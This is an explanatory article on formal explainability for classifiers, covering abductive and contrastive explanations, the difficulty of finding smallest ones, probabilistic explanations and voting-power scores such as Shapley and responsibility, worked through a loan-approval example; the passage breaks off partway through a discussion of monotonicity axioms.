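# Which of Many Valid Explanations Should a User See? Smallest Explanations and Scores That Summarise Them All

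## What is a valid explanation of a decision, and why are there often many?

Explainable artificial intelligence research tries to make the decisions of computer systems intelligible to the people who run them or are affected by them. Its best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, work by sampling. They feed a model many variations of an input and estimate from the outputs how much each part of the input mattered. In a smaller branch, formal explainability, an explanation is a statement that follows logically from a full description of the system, so it holds for every possible input, not only those sampled.

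A proof can establish whether an explanation is valid, but not which valid explanation to give. A single decision can have three valid explanations, or several hundred billion, each correct and free of superfluous parts, and someone who asks why they got a loan will read only one or two.

### Features, instances and a loan

A classifier is a procedure that takes a fixed list of inputs, called features, and returns one of a finite number of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". The features are numbered $1, \dots, m$, and feature $i$ takes its values from a domain $D_i$ (ages, credit scores, letters of the alphabet). The feature space $\mathbb{F}$ is the set of all combinations of values, and the classifier is a function $\kappa$ from $\mathbb{F}$ to the classes. An instance is one point $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ in $\mathbb{F}$, for example one applicant, and the decision to be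 explained is $c = \kappa(\mathbf{v})$. The definitions below don't depend on how $\kappa$ works internally, so it may be a neural network, a decision tree or a hand-written rule.

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, use a hand-written rule with four features. The lender approves a loan if

(age > 20 and purpose = education) or (credit score > 700) or (bank balance > 50,000).

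The applicant is 30, wants the money for education, and has a credit score of 750 and a balance of 60,000. Every condition in the rule holds, so the lender approves.

### Abductive explanations: what was enough

One way to answer "why was this approved?" is to name some features whose values were enough to secure the approval, whatever the other features might have been. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a set of features $X$ that does this with nothing to spare. In symbols, $X$ must satisfy

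$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c\big)$$

and no proper subset of $X$ may satisfy it too. In words: every conceivable instance that agrees with the actual one on the features in $X$ gets the same decision.

The set {credit} is an AXp. If the score stays at 750, the loan is approved even when everything else changes for the worse, so that the applicant is 18, wants a car and has an empty account. Removing the set's only member leaves the empty set, which does not guarantee approval, since the lender refuses some people. {bank} is an AXp for the same reason. The third is {age, purpose}. Fixing both values satisfies the first condition of the rule, but if either can change, the lender turns down some possible applicants, such as an 18-year-old who is studying or a 30-year-old who is buying a car, both with a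 poor score and little in the bank.

There are no other minimal explanations. A set that contains neither credit nor bank, and is missing age, purpose or both, leaves enough features free to make all three conditions fail. Sets such as {age, credit} also guarantee approval, but age is unnecessary in them. The literature calls any set that guarantees the decision, minimal or not, a weak AXp.

The formula fixes features at their actual values. The explanation {credit} therefore means, strictly, that anybody with a score of 750 would have got the loan, and it does not include the threshold of 700.

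The idea has several names. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) introduced "prime-implicant explanations" for one family of probabilistic models. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) extended the approach to any model that can be written as logical or arithmetical constraints, including neural networks, and is the source of the word "abductive". Others call the same thing a "sufficient reason".

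### Contrastive explanations: what would have to change

People often want something else from an explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, set the question "Why did I get the loan?" beside "Why didn't I get the loan?" The second compares what happened with an outcome the person had hoped for, and a list of sufficient features is a poor reply to it. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a set of features $Y$ that, if allowed to change, can alter the decision:

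$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{j \notin Y} (x_j = v_j)\Big] \wedge \big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c\big)$$

Again no proper subset may do. The quantifier has changed from "for all" to "there exists", so a CXp promises only that some change to these features would flip the decision. Plenty of changes to them may not. (Researchers on the robustness of models know the same object as an adversarial example, a minimal alteration of the input that makes the model change its answer; Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, spell out the link.)

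For the approved applicant, the contrastive question is what would have had to be different for the lender to refuse. The answer follows from the AXps. Each AXp guarantees approval on its own, so a refusal is possible only if at least one feature in every AXp changes. The AXps are {credit}, {bank} and {age, purpose}, so credit and the bank balance must both change, along with either age or purpose. The only two CXps are therefore {age, credit, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank}.

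This derivation uses hitting set duality. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the AXps of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. They built on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

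An AXp and a CXp of the same decision must share a feature. If they didn't, one could hold the AXp's features fixed and change those in the CXp until the decision flipped, which would contradict the AXp's guarantee. Conversely, any set that overlaps with every CXp guarantees the decision, because the features outside it contain no complete CXp and so no change to them can flip the decision. The AXps are therefore the minimal sets that overlap with every CXp, and vice versa. Working the loan example backwards confirms this, since the minimal sets that overlap with both {age, credit, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank} are {credit}, {bank} and {age, purpose}.

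The same lender refuses a 30-year-old who is buying a car and has a score of 600 and a balance of 10,000. This person has three CXps of one feature each, {purpose}, {credit} and {bank}, since changing any one of them could have reversed the decision. The only AXp is {purpose, credit, bank}. The CXps are probably more useful here, because each identifies a single feature that could have made the difference.

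### Relevant features

A feature is relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one AXp. By duality, CXps can be used instead, since *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature is in some AXp if and only if it is in some CXp. For the approved applicant, all four features are relevant. For the refused applicant, age is irrelevant even though the rule mentions it, because at 30 the applicant already passes the age test and no other age would bring an approval. The same feature can therefore be relevant to one person's result and irrelevant to another's.

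Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, add the stricter notion of a necessary feature, which is one that occurs in every AXp. The approved applicant has no necessary features, and whichever AXp the lender picks, another shares no features with it. This is a reason to be careful about showing only one explanation.

### Subset-minimal and smallest

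"Minimal" has two meanings in this literature. An explanation is subset-minimal if no feature can be removed without invalidating it, as the definitions of AXp and CXp require. It is a smallest explanation (also "minimum-size" or "cardinality-minimal") if no other explanation of the decision has fewer features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that the second property is strictly stronger. All three AXps of the approved loan are subset-minimal, but only {credit} and {bank} are smallest, because they have one feature each and {age, purpose} has two. Both CXps have three features, so both are smallest. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) notes that a smallest AXp is generally harder to find than an arbitrary one, because the search has to consider all the candidates.

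Even a very simple system can have more than one valid explanation for a decision. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) study finite automata, machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. The features are the letters in their positions. One of their automata accepts the word *bbbbb*. Tracing the run shows that it reaches an accepting state after two letters, which suggests the first two *b*'s as an explanation, and this explanation is valid. But the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a *b* in third place, so the third letter alone is also a valid explanation, and a shorter one that the trace does not suggest.

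Small explanations are often preferred because, as Ignatiev and colleagues wrote in 2018, they are "generally accepted as easier for human decision makers to understand". Bassan and colleagues call the preference a well-established principle in their introduction and "a common assumption in the literature" a few pages later. The second description is safer, since whether people understand shorter explanations better has to be tested by experiment.

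### How the numbers grow

Three explanations are no burden to anyone. The trouble is how fast the count can rise. Take $2k$ yes/no features in pairs and a classifier that answers "yes" when

$$(a_1 \vee b_1) \wedge (a_2 \vee b_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (a_k \vee b_k)$$

and let every feature be true. To guarantee the "yes" one must secure each bracket, and one feature from each pair is enough for that. An AXp is therefore a choice of $a_i$ or $b_i$ for every $i$, and there are $2^k$ such choices. The CXps are just the pairs $\{a_i, b_i\}$, because making one bracket false takes both of its members and flips the whole answer. With 20 pairs there are 20 CXps and 1,048,576 AXps.

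All of these AXps have exactly $k$ features. Asking for a smallest one rules out nothing.

There can also be far more CXps than AXps. Swapping "and" with "or" in the formula, so that the classifier requires at least one complete pair, gives $k$ AXps and $2^k$ CXps. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that both imbalances occur for automata. In general, when the explanations of one kind share no features and each contains at least two, there are exponentially many explanations of the other kind.

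Models trained on real data behave in much the same way. Audemard and colleagues trained decision trees on 90 standard data sets, drew up to 100 decisions at random for each tree, and counted the explanations. The medians per decision for five of the data sets are:

| Data set | AXps | Smallest AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (criminal risk scores) | 16 | 2 | 13 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 2 | 54 |
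| Spambase (e-mail) | 15,712 | 4 | 50 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 14,849,376 | 32 | 62 |
| Lending loan | 459,258,918,095,775 | 3 | 157 |

One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 AXps, and two that the researchers chose to display differ in many pixels. The counts in the column of smallest AXps are mostly far lower, but for the 3s and 8s they go up to 3,072 for a single decision, and the same researchers prove that even the number of smallest AXps can be exponential for a decision tree. CXps are few in all five rows, but this shouldn't be assumed for models other than decision trees. In the automata experiments of Cuartas Granada and colleagues, there were on average 50 AXps and 255 CXps.

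Some of these explanations probably differ in uninteresting ways. The trees split numerical columns into yes/no features, such as whether an income exceeds some threshold, and the definition of an AXp lets every feature vary independently. Two explanations may then differ only in which threshold they mention for the same column. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study the case where features depend on each other. Suppose a classifier accepts anyone who is a woman or is pregnant, and the instance is a pregnant woman. Formally, there are two AXps, one for each feature. But only women can be pregnant, so the explanation by pregnancy adds nothing to the explanation by sex.

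Quantifying only over instances that can really occur can, on its own, make the problem worse. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier outputs the value of the last feature, and a constraint makes that feature true if and only if about half or more of the others are. With 21 features, all true, the ordinary definition gives one AXp, the last feature. Restricting the definition to possible instances makes any ten of the other twenty features an explanation too, which adds 184,756 more. Cooper and Amgoud reasonably call these superfluous, since the classifier doesn't use any of the twenty. So a long list of explanations can mean that there were many independent routes to the decision, as there were for the loan, or that the features depend on one another, and the count alone doesn't show which.

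### One explanation, all of them, or a summary

Biradar and colleagues argue that a single AXp is insufficient. Suppose the lender shows the approved applicant only {age, purpose}. The applicant can infer that age and purpose mattered, but not whether the credit score played any part or counted for more than age. Arguably it did count for more, because credit was enough by itself while age needed help from purpose, but only someone who has seen both explanations can tell.

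Showing {credit} instead gives a shorter message with the same kind of gap. An applicant who reads it may well wrongly conclude that the loan depended on the score, when an applicant with a score of 600 would still have been approved on two separate grounds. The gap is much wider on the lending data of Audemard and colleagues, where a typical AXp contains 16 features and a typical decision has 226 relevant features.

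Their objection to showing every explanation is that the full list can be too long to understand. This clearly applies to a list of nearly half a quadrillion explanations, but not to the loan example, where anyone can read all three and learn more than from one. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, see a difficulty even with short lists. In their example, a model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and one of its predictions has just two AXps, {education, hours worked} and {education, marital status}. A user still has no way to tell which of the two to rely on.

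When a decision has many AXps or CXps, Cuartas Granada and colleagues ask which one is best to present to a user. They call one of minimal size the "obvious answer". The alternative is "a result that records the influence of all explanations", which in practice means a score for each feature, computed from the whole set. A smallest explanation keeps the form of a proof that a reader can follow, but several explanations may tie for smallest. This happens with {credit} and {bank} for the loan, with the two AXps of the income prediction, and with all $2^k$ explanations in the example with the pairs.

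## What does it take to show a smallest explanation, and what does it guarantee?

Short explanations take less time to read. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, cite Miller (1956) for the view that more than nine features is probably too many for a person.

When all features have the same number of values, a shorter explanation is also more general, because it leaves more features free. With $m$ yes/no features, an explanation that fixes $k$ of them applies to $2^{m-k}$ possible instances, so fixing one feature fewer doubles its coverage. When features have different numbers of values, a smallest explanation may not be the most general one. Fixing one feature with a thousand possible values leaves a thousandth of the feature space, while fixing two yes/no features leaves a quarter.

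### Deleting features one at a time

The standard algorithm for finding an AXp starts from the full set of features, which always guarantees the decision. It removes each feature in turn, tests whether the remaining ones still guarantee the decision, and puts the feature back if they don't. The features left after one pass form an AXp.

One pass is enough because adding features to a set that guarantees the decision never breaks the guarantee. A feature that could not be removed from the larger set therefore still cannot be removed after the set shrinks, so $m$ features take $m$ tests.

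Which AXp the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it tests the features. The approved loan applicant's AXps are {credit}, {bank} and {age, purpose}. If the algorithm tests credit first, then bank, age and purpose, it drops credit because the bank balance is enough. It then drops the bank balance because age and purpose are enough together. It can't drop either of those, so it ends with {age, purpose}. In the reverse order, it drops purpose, age and bank, and ends with {credit}.

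The same thing happens with the automaton of Cuartas Granada and colleagues that accepts *bbbbb*. Tracing the run gives the first two letters as an explanation, although the third letter alone is enough. A pass that starts at the end of the word drops the fifth, fourth and third letters, since the first two are enough, and with the third letter gone it can't find the shorter explanation. A pass that leaves the third letter until last ends with just that letter.

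The gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when $a \vee (b_1 \wedge \dots \wedge b_{99})$ holds, and all 100 features are true. The algorithm returns an explanation with 99 features if it tests $a$ first, and one with a single feature if it tests $a$ last. Both are AXps, and nothing in the longer one shows that a shorter one exists.

### Searching for a smallest explanation

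Trying every order would take far too long, so the usual method goes through the contrastive explanations instead. By hitting set duality, a smallest AXp is a smallest set that shares a feature with every CXp. The difficulty is that nobody has the list of CXps at the start. The algorithm builds it up as it goes:

1. Find a smallest set that overlaps with every CXp found so far.
2. Test whether this set guarantees the decision. If it does, stop.
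3. If it doesn't, some change to the other features flips the decision, so they contain a CXp. Extract it by deletion, add it to the list and go back to step 1.

For the approved loan, the first candidate is the empty set, which guarantees nothing. Suppose the algorithm then extracts {age, credit, bank}. One of the smallest sets that overlap with this is {age}, but the lender refuses some 30-year-olds, and the remaining features are the other CXp, {purpose, credit, bank}. The smallest sets that overlap with both CXps are {credit} and {bank}. The algorithm picks one of these, which passes the test, and stops.

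The answer is a smallest AXp. Every AXp overlaps with every CXp, including those on the list, so no AXp can have fewer features than the candidate.

Step 1 is an optimisation problem in its own right. One can write it as an integer linear program, with a variable $z_i$ that is 1 if feature $i$ is in the set and 0 if not:

$$\min \sum_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in Y} z_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every known CXp } Y.$$

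The alternative is a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies all compulsory logical conditions and as many optional ones as it can. Here the compulsory conditions are the overlaps, and each optional condition is that a particular feature is left out of the explanation. Cuartas Granada and colleagues point out that their procedure for listing explanations needs only this change to produce a smallest one first.

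*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, explains that finding any AXp takes a linear number of checks, while finding a smallest one relies on hitting-set optimisation. That optimisation is hard, and the algorithm may have to repeat it for every new CXp, of which there can be exponentially many.

### How hard it is for different models

The amount of computation the extra demand adds depends on the model. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. No such method exists for NP-hard problems unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

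Finding a smallest explanation can be harder than that. It requires deciding whether *there exists* a set of at most $k$ features such that *all* instances that match the given one on those features get the same decision. Problems with this pair of quantifiers form the class $\Sigma_2^p$. For the hardest of them, even checking a proposed answer may mean searching through all the instances. Checking is fast for decision trees, because it only requires going through the paths that lead to a different class and confirming that the values of the chosen features contradict each one.

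| Model | Finding any AXp | Finding a smallest AXp |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-hard |
| $k$ nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance, fixed odd $k$ | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbour ($k = 1$), yes/no features | polynomial | NP-hard |
| $k$ nearest neighbours ($k \geq 3$), yes/no features | intractable | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
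| Random forest | intractable | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Neural network | intractable | $\Sigma_2^p$-hard |

Subercaseaux and colleagues collect results, going back to work by Barceló and others in 2020, on the smallest explanations of linear models, decision trees and neural networks. The results for random forests, which take a majority vote over many decision trees, come from *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021).

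*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) proves the nearest-neighbour results. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new instance the majority label of the $k$ examples closest to it. The proof for $k = 1$ and yes/no features shows why a smallest explanation is hard to find. It starts from vertex cover, a classic NP-complete problem that takes a network of points joined by lines and asks for the smallest set of points that touches every line. Each point becomes a feature, and the instance to explain has the value 0 everywhere. Each line becomes a negative example with 1s at its two end points, along with two positive examples that each have only one of those 1s. The instance is closer to the positive examples, so its label is positive. A set of features guarantees that label exactly when the matching points touch every line.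 Deletion quickly finds a set from which no point can be removed without leaving a line untouched, but finding the smallest such set means solving vertex cover.

For neural networks and tree ensembles, Bassan and colleagues show that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an explanation within any bounded factor of the smallest, such as ten times its length. This result applies when a data set stands in for the space of possible instances, and it holds even if the data set has a single point. They do get good approximations for "global" explanations, which are sets of features that determine the model's output on average over all instances, provided the data set is fixed and the features are independent. Global explanations don't account for an individual decision, such as the one on a particular person's loan.

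These are worst-case results, and solvers are often faster. Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for single-neighbour classifiers with hundreds of features and thousands of stored examples in under two minutes, including for NP-hard variants of the problem.

Another option is to change what counts as an explanation. For random forests, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues define a "majoritary reason" as a set of features that guarantees the individual votes of more than half the trees, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. It always guarantees the forest's decision, but it may include features that the decision doesn't need. A simple greedy pass finds one, and a MaxSAT solver can then search for short ones and stop at any time with the best so far. The sets found this way were typically much shorter than ordinary AXps, which have no redundant features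 but aren't chosen to be short.

### Linear models that may abstain

Linear models are the exception in the table. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In an example from Subercaseaux and colleagues, five yes/no features have weights $(5, 1, -3, 2, -1)$, the threshold is 5 and the instance is $(1, 0, 0, 1, 1)$. The score is $5 + 2 - 1 = 6$, which is above the threshold, so the decision is positive.

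If all the features are free, the score can fall as low as $-4$. Fixing the first feature raises this minimum by 5, the third by 3 and the fourth by 2. The other two already have their worst values, so fixing them adds nothing. The minimum has to rise by 9 to reach the threshold, and the two largest gains total only 8, so the smallest AXp is {1, 3, 4}. In general, one fixes features in decreasing order of gain until the minimum reaches the threshold.

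In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha extend this to linear models with a reject option, which abstain when the score falls between two thresholds, perhaps so that a person can decide. If the model does answer, sorting the features still works. An explanation of an abstention must keep the score's lowest possible value above the lower threshold and its highest possible value below the upper one. A feature that helps a lot with one condition may help little with the other, so no single ranking of the features is right. They write the problem as an integer linear program with two constraints, which is NP-hard in theory.

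They tested the method on ten public data sets with between 4 and 784 features, using logistic regression as the linear model. The main comparison was with an earlier method that also gives valid AXps but doesn't look for a smallest one. The average numbers of features on four of the data sets were:

| Data set (number of features) | Answered: smallest | Answered: earlier method | Abstained: smallest | Abstained: earlier method |
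|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote (4) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.60 | 2.73 |
| Spambase (57) | 28.20 | 30.19 | 44.03 | 48.89 |
| Sonar (60) | 42.33 | 52.44 | 39.33 | 48.80 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s (784) | 253.2 | 361.3 | 533.0 | 573.3 |

The reductions in size range from nothing to about 30 per cent. I left one odd row out of the table. For abstentions on the Heart Disease data, the supposedly smallest explanations average 6.84 features, more than the average of 6.61 for the others.

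That can't happen if both averages cover the same cases, so there is probably an error. The average for abstentions on the digits also comes from only three images.

The smallest explanations were also much faster to compute. On the digits, they took an average of 23 milliseconds when the model answered and 167 when it abstained, compared with more than a minute for the earlier method. These timings don't show that smallest explanations are fast to compute in general. The earlier method calls a solver once per feature, but for a linear model a simple sum gives the floor and the ceiling, so a well-written deletion pass would presumably be fast too.

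The length of the explanations is a bigger problem. A reader who can cope with nine features can't use an explanation with 253 pixels, even with a proof that no shorter one exists.

### Ties

When explanations tie for smallest, the choice between them can change what the user learns. In the income example of Yu and colleagues, the model adds up weights from three small decision trees and predicts an income below 50,000 dollars if the total is negative. For a separated salesman with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week, the total is $-0.4073$. Fixing his education and hours keeps the total at or below $-0.0010$, just below zero, whatever his other features are. Fixing his education and marital status also guarantees a negative total, so whether he learns that his hours mattered or that his separation did depends on which explanation he sees.

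Linear models can have a huge number of explanations tied for smallest. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a model with 1,000 yes/no features, where the first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the threshold is 1,250. If every feature is 1, an AXp consists of the first feature and any 250 of the other 999. All of these AXps have 251 features, and the number of them has 243 digits. Sorting by gain finds one immediately, but which one it finds may well depend on the order of the columns in the data.

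### The fewest changes

A smallest CXp consists of the fewest features whose values would have to change for the decision to change. It is close to two older ideas, counterfactual explanations and minimum edit distance. A counterfactual explanation is a specific instance that gets a different decision. When distance is the number of features that differ, the features changed in a closest counterfactual form a smallest CXp, as Bassan and colleagues note. The counterfactual also gives the new values, which the CXp omits. For automata, the size of a smallest CXp corresponds to the minimum edit distance, here the fewest letters one must replace to turn a rejected word into an accepted one.

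Smallest CXps are often easier to find than smallest AXps, because the question contains only "there exists": is there an instance with a different decision that differs in at most $k$ features? For a decision tree, one can go through the paths that end in another class, count the features on which the instance disagrees with each path, and take the lowest count. For neural networks the problem is NP-hard, still a step below $\Sigma_2^p$. For nearest neighbours with yes/no features it is NP-complete, but the resulting explanation can be small enough to inspect easily. In an example from Barceló and colleagues, a handwritten 4 becomes a 9 after changes to 13 of its 784 pixels.

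The edit distance doesn't always reflect how complicated the reason is, though. Suppose an automaton rejects any word that contains an *x*, and the word is *xxxxx*. All five letters must change before the automaton accepts it, so the only CXp has five features. Yet any single *x* fully explains the rejection. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that the gap between the sizes of the two kinds of explanation can grow without limit, and conclude that the edit distance alone can mislead.

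Ties are common here too. The refused loan applicant's three single-feature CXps are tied for size, although saving another 40,000 is a very different task from raising a credit score by 100 points.

### Shorter sets with a weaker guarantee

If even the smallest AXp is too long, one can ask for less certainty. A probabilistic explanation is a set of features $X$ that secures the decision for a large enough share of the instances that agree with it:

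$$\Pr_{\mathbf{x}}\big(\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c \mid x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big) \geq \delta.$$

With $\delta = 1$ this is the ordinary guarantee. In the example with five features, the smallest AXp was {1, 3, 4}. Dropping feature 4 leaves three features free, which gives eight possible instances, and seven of them get the same decision. So {1, 3} is an explanation at any $\delta$ up to 0.875.

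Allowing a small chance of error can make an explanation much smaller. In the model with 1,000 features, a full guarantee takes 251 features. If each of the other 999 features is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the first feature alone secures the decision with a probability of at least 0.999999. The others need to contribute 250 in total and on average contribute about 500, so they almost never fall short.

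The savings on real data are smaller but still large. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) explains the decisions of random forests with $\delta$ at 0.95. The average explanation length fell from 12.3 features to 3.2 on a set of German credit data and from 21.5 to 2.9 on radar measurements of the ionosphere. It fell only from 6.8 to 6.4 on an artificial data set whose labels depend on parity (whether a count is odd or even).

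One drawback of probabilistic explanations is that they are harder to compute, because adding a feature to a set can lower the probability. In the five-feature example, fixing feature 3 alone gives $7/16$, and fixing feature 2 as well lowers it to $3/8$, because feature 2 has a value that counts against the decision. A feature that could not be deleted earlier may therefore become removable later, and a set may contain a smaller explanation even when no single feature can be removed from it. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports that smallest probabilistic explanations are hard even to approximate for neural networks and decision trees, and names linear models as the main positive result so far.

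That result is by Subercaseaux and colleagues. Their method ranks the features by how much they help the decision, estimates the probabilities by sampling and adds features in that order until the estimate reaches the target. Sampling can't determine whether the true probability reaches the target when the two are almost equal, so they pick the target at random from a narrow band around the requested $\delta$, which makes this unlikely. They argue that a bank's customer won't care whether an explanation holds for 95 per cent of applicants or for 94.9997 per cent.

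The percentage is usually a share of all possible combinations of feature values, not of applicants. The definitions in these examples count every combination equally, including those that no real person has. A set that holds for 95 per cent of combinations may therefore hold for a very different percentage of applicants.

A high threshold can also be too easy to meet. Fernandes and Rocha included Anchors, a popular sampling method that looks for short rules with a precision of at least 95 per cent. On a credit card data set where one class is very common, its explanations of answered cases had 0.19 features on average, so most of them must have been empty. A rule with no conditions meets the threshold if at least 95 per cent of cases get the same answer.

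Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, object to sampling methods because the same explanation may fit both an approved and a declined loan, in which case it doesn't explain why the second was declined. Any probabilistic explanation that falls short of certainty has the same weakness. It does add a figure for how often an application that fits the explanation gets the opposite decision, but an applicant can use that figure only if the lender shows it along with the features.

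## How can all the explanations be summarised in one score per feature?

With an influence score, the lender doesn't have to choose among the approved applicant's three AXps, {credit}, {bank} and {age, purpose}. The score gives each feature a number that takes all three AXps into account, so the length of the answer depends on the number of features rather than the number of explanations.

There are many ways to compute such a number, and most of them come from the study of voting.

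### Features as voters

Since the 1940s, researchers have tried to measure how much influence each member of an assembly has. A party's number of seats is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of 100 seats, and a motion needs 51 votes. Any two parties can pass it together and none can pass it alone, so the party with 2 seats has as much influence as the others. A power index is a formula for calculating each voter's influence from the winning coalitions.

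Biradar and colleagues (2023) applied power indices to AXps, and *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to more indices. The features are the voters, and a set of features wins if fixing their values guarantees the decision. The AXps are the minimal winning coalitions, meaning winning sets that no longer win if any feature is removed.

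### Four scores for one loan

Write $\mathbb{A}$ for the set of all AXps of a decision and $\mathbb{A}_i$ for those that contain feature $i$. Formal feature attribution (FFA) is the share of the AXps that contain the feature:

$$\mathrm{FFA}(i) = \frac{|\mathbb{A}_i|}{|\mathbb{A}|}$$

Yu and colleagues proposed this score under this name. It ranks features in the same order as the Holler-Packel index, a measure of voting power from the early 1980s. It is easy for a lender to explain because it is the percentage of explanations that use the feature. For the approved applicant, each feature is in exactly one of the three AXps, so each scores 1/3.

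FFA ignores how long the explanations are. A feature that occurs in many AXps of two features arguably matters more than one that occurs in equally many AXps of ten. Weighted FFA takes this into account:

$$\mathrm{WFFA}(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|} \sum_{X \in \mathbb{A}_i} \frac{1}{|X|}$$

In effect, each AXp contributes one point, split equally among its features, and a feature's score is its share of all the points. This ranks features in the same order as the Deegan-Packel index from 1978. Credit gets the whole point from {credit}, while age and purpose get half a point each, so the scores are 1/3 each for credit and bank and 1/6 each for age and purpose. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, FFA and weighted FFA were almost identical after rescaling, so the difference may matter less on real data than in this example.

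The responsibility score looks only at the smallest AXp that contains the feature:

$$R(i) = \max_{X \in \mathbb{A}_i} \frac{1}{|X|}$$

with a score of 0 if there is no such AXp. Biradar and colleagues named it after the "degree of responsibility", which Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern introduced in 2004 to measure how strongly something caused an outcome. Credit and bank score 1, and age and purpose score 1/2.

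The logic-based Shapley score also uses winning sets that aren't minimal. Let $v(S) = 1$ if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the decision, and $v(S) = 0$ if not. With $m$ features in all, the score is

$$\varphi(i) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

If we fix the features one at a time in random order, the decision becomes guaranteed at some point, and $\varphi(i)$ is the probability that feature $i$ is the one that guarantees it. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture, and a year later he and Martin Shubik applied it to committees.

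Four features have 24 possible orders. Age completes the guarantee only in the 2 orders where purpose comes first and age second, so it scores 2/24, or 1/12. Purpose scores the same. Credit completes the guarantee in the 6 orders where it comes first, in 2 where it follows only age and in 2 where it follows only purpose, so it scores 10/24, or 5/12. The bank balance also scores 5/12.

| Score | Credit | Bank | Age | Purpose | Sum |
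|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Weighted FFA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Logic-based Shapley | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |

The scales differ, so a score means little to a reader who doesn't know which formula produced it. For example, the refused applicant's only AXp is {purpose, credit, bank}, and each of those three features has an FFA of 1 but scores 1/3 under every other formula. A feature with an FFA of 1 is necessary, meaning that it is in every AXp. In the income example of Yu and colleagues, the AXps are {education, hours worked} and {education, marital status}, so education has an FFA of 1, while hours worked and marital status each have an FFA of 1/2.

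### Responsibility and the smallest explanations

Of the four scores, responsibility has the closest connection to showing a smallest explanation. If the smallest AXps of a decision have $k$ features, a feature scores $1/k$ if it belongs to one of them and less if it doesn't. So the features that share the top score are precisely those that occur in at least one smallest AXp. The top score also shows how long the smallest explanations are; for example, a top score of 1/3 means they have three features.

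A reader can't tell from the scores how the features combine. If the smallest AXps are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, all four features score 1/2, but features 1 and 3 are not enough together. This problem doesn't arise when the top score is 1, as it is for the approved loan, because each top feature is then an explanation by itself.

### What the axioms mean for a reader

To find a reason to prefer one formula to another, Biradar and colleagues list properties a score might have, called axioms, and prove which formula follows from each set of axioms. Their Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices are FFA and weighted FFA without the division by the number of AXps. For the approved loan, the Holler-Packel index is 1 for every feature, and the Deegan-Packel index is 1 for credit and bank and 1/2 for the other two. Leaving out the division doesn't change how features rank within a decision, but it does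 change comparisons between decisions.

All their scores satisfy two of the axioms. *Null feature* requires a score of 0 for any feature that is in no AXp. The scores are also positive for every feature that is in one, so a score of 0 proves that the feature was irrelevant. *Symmetry* requires that reordering the features doesn't change their scores. Age and purpose are interchangeable in the approved loan, so they must get the same score. The deletion algorithm lacks this property because its result depends on the order of the features.

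*Monotonicity* compares decisions. In the version called minimal monotonicity, a feature's score may not fall when it keeps all its AXps and gains new ones, and it must stay the same if the AXps that contain it stay the same. A second lender in the same paper approves a loan if

(age < 20 and purpose = education) or (age > 30 and purpose = real estate and credit score > 700) or (credit score > 700 and bank balance > 300,000) or (age > 25 and bank balance > 1,000,000).

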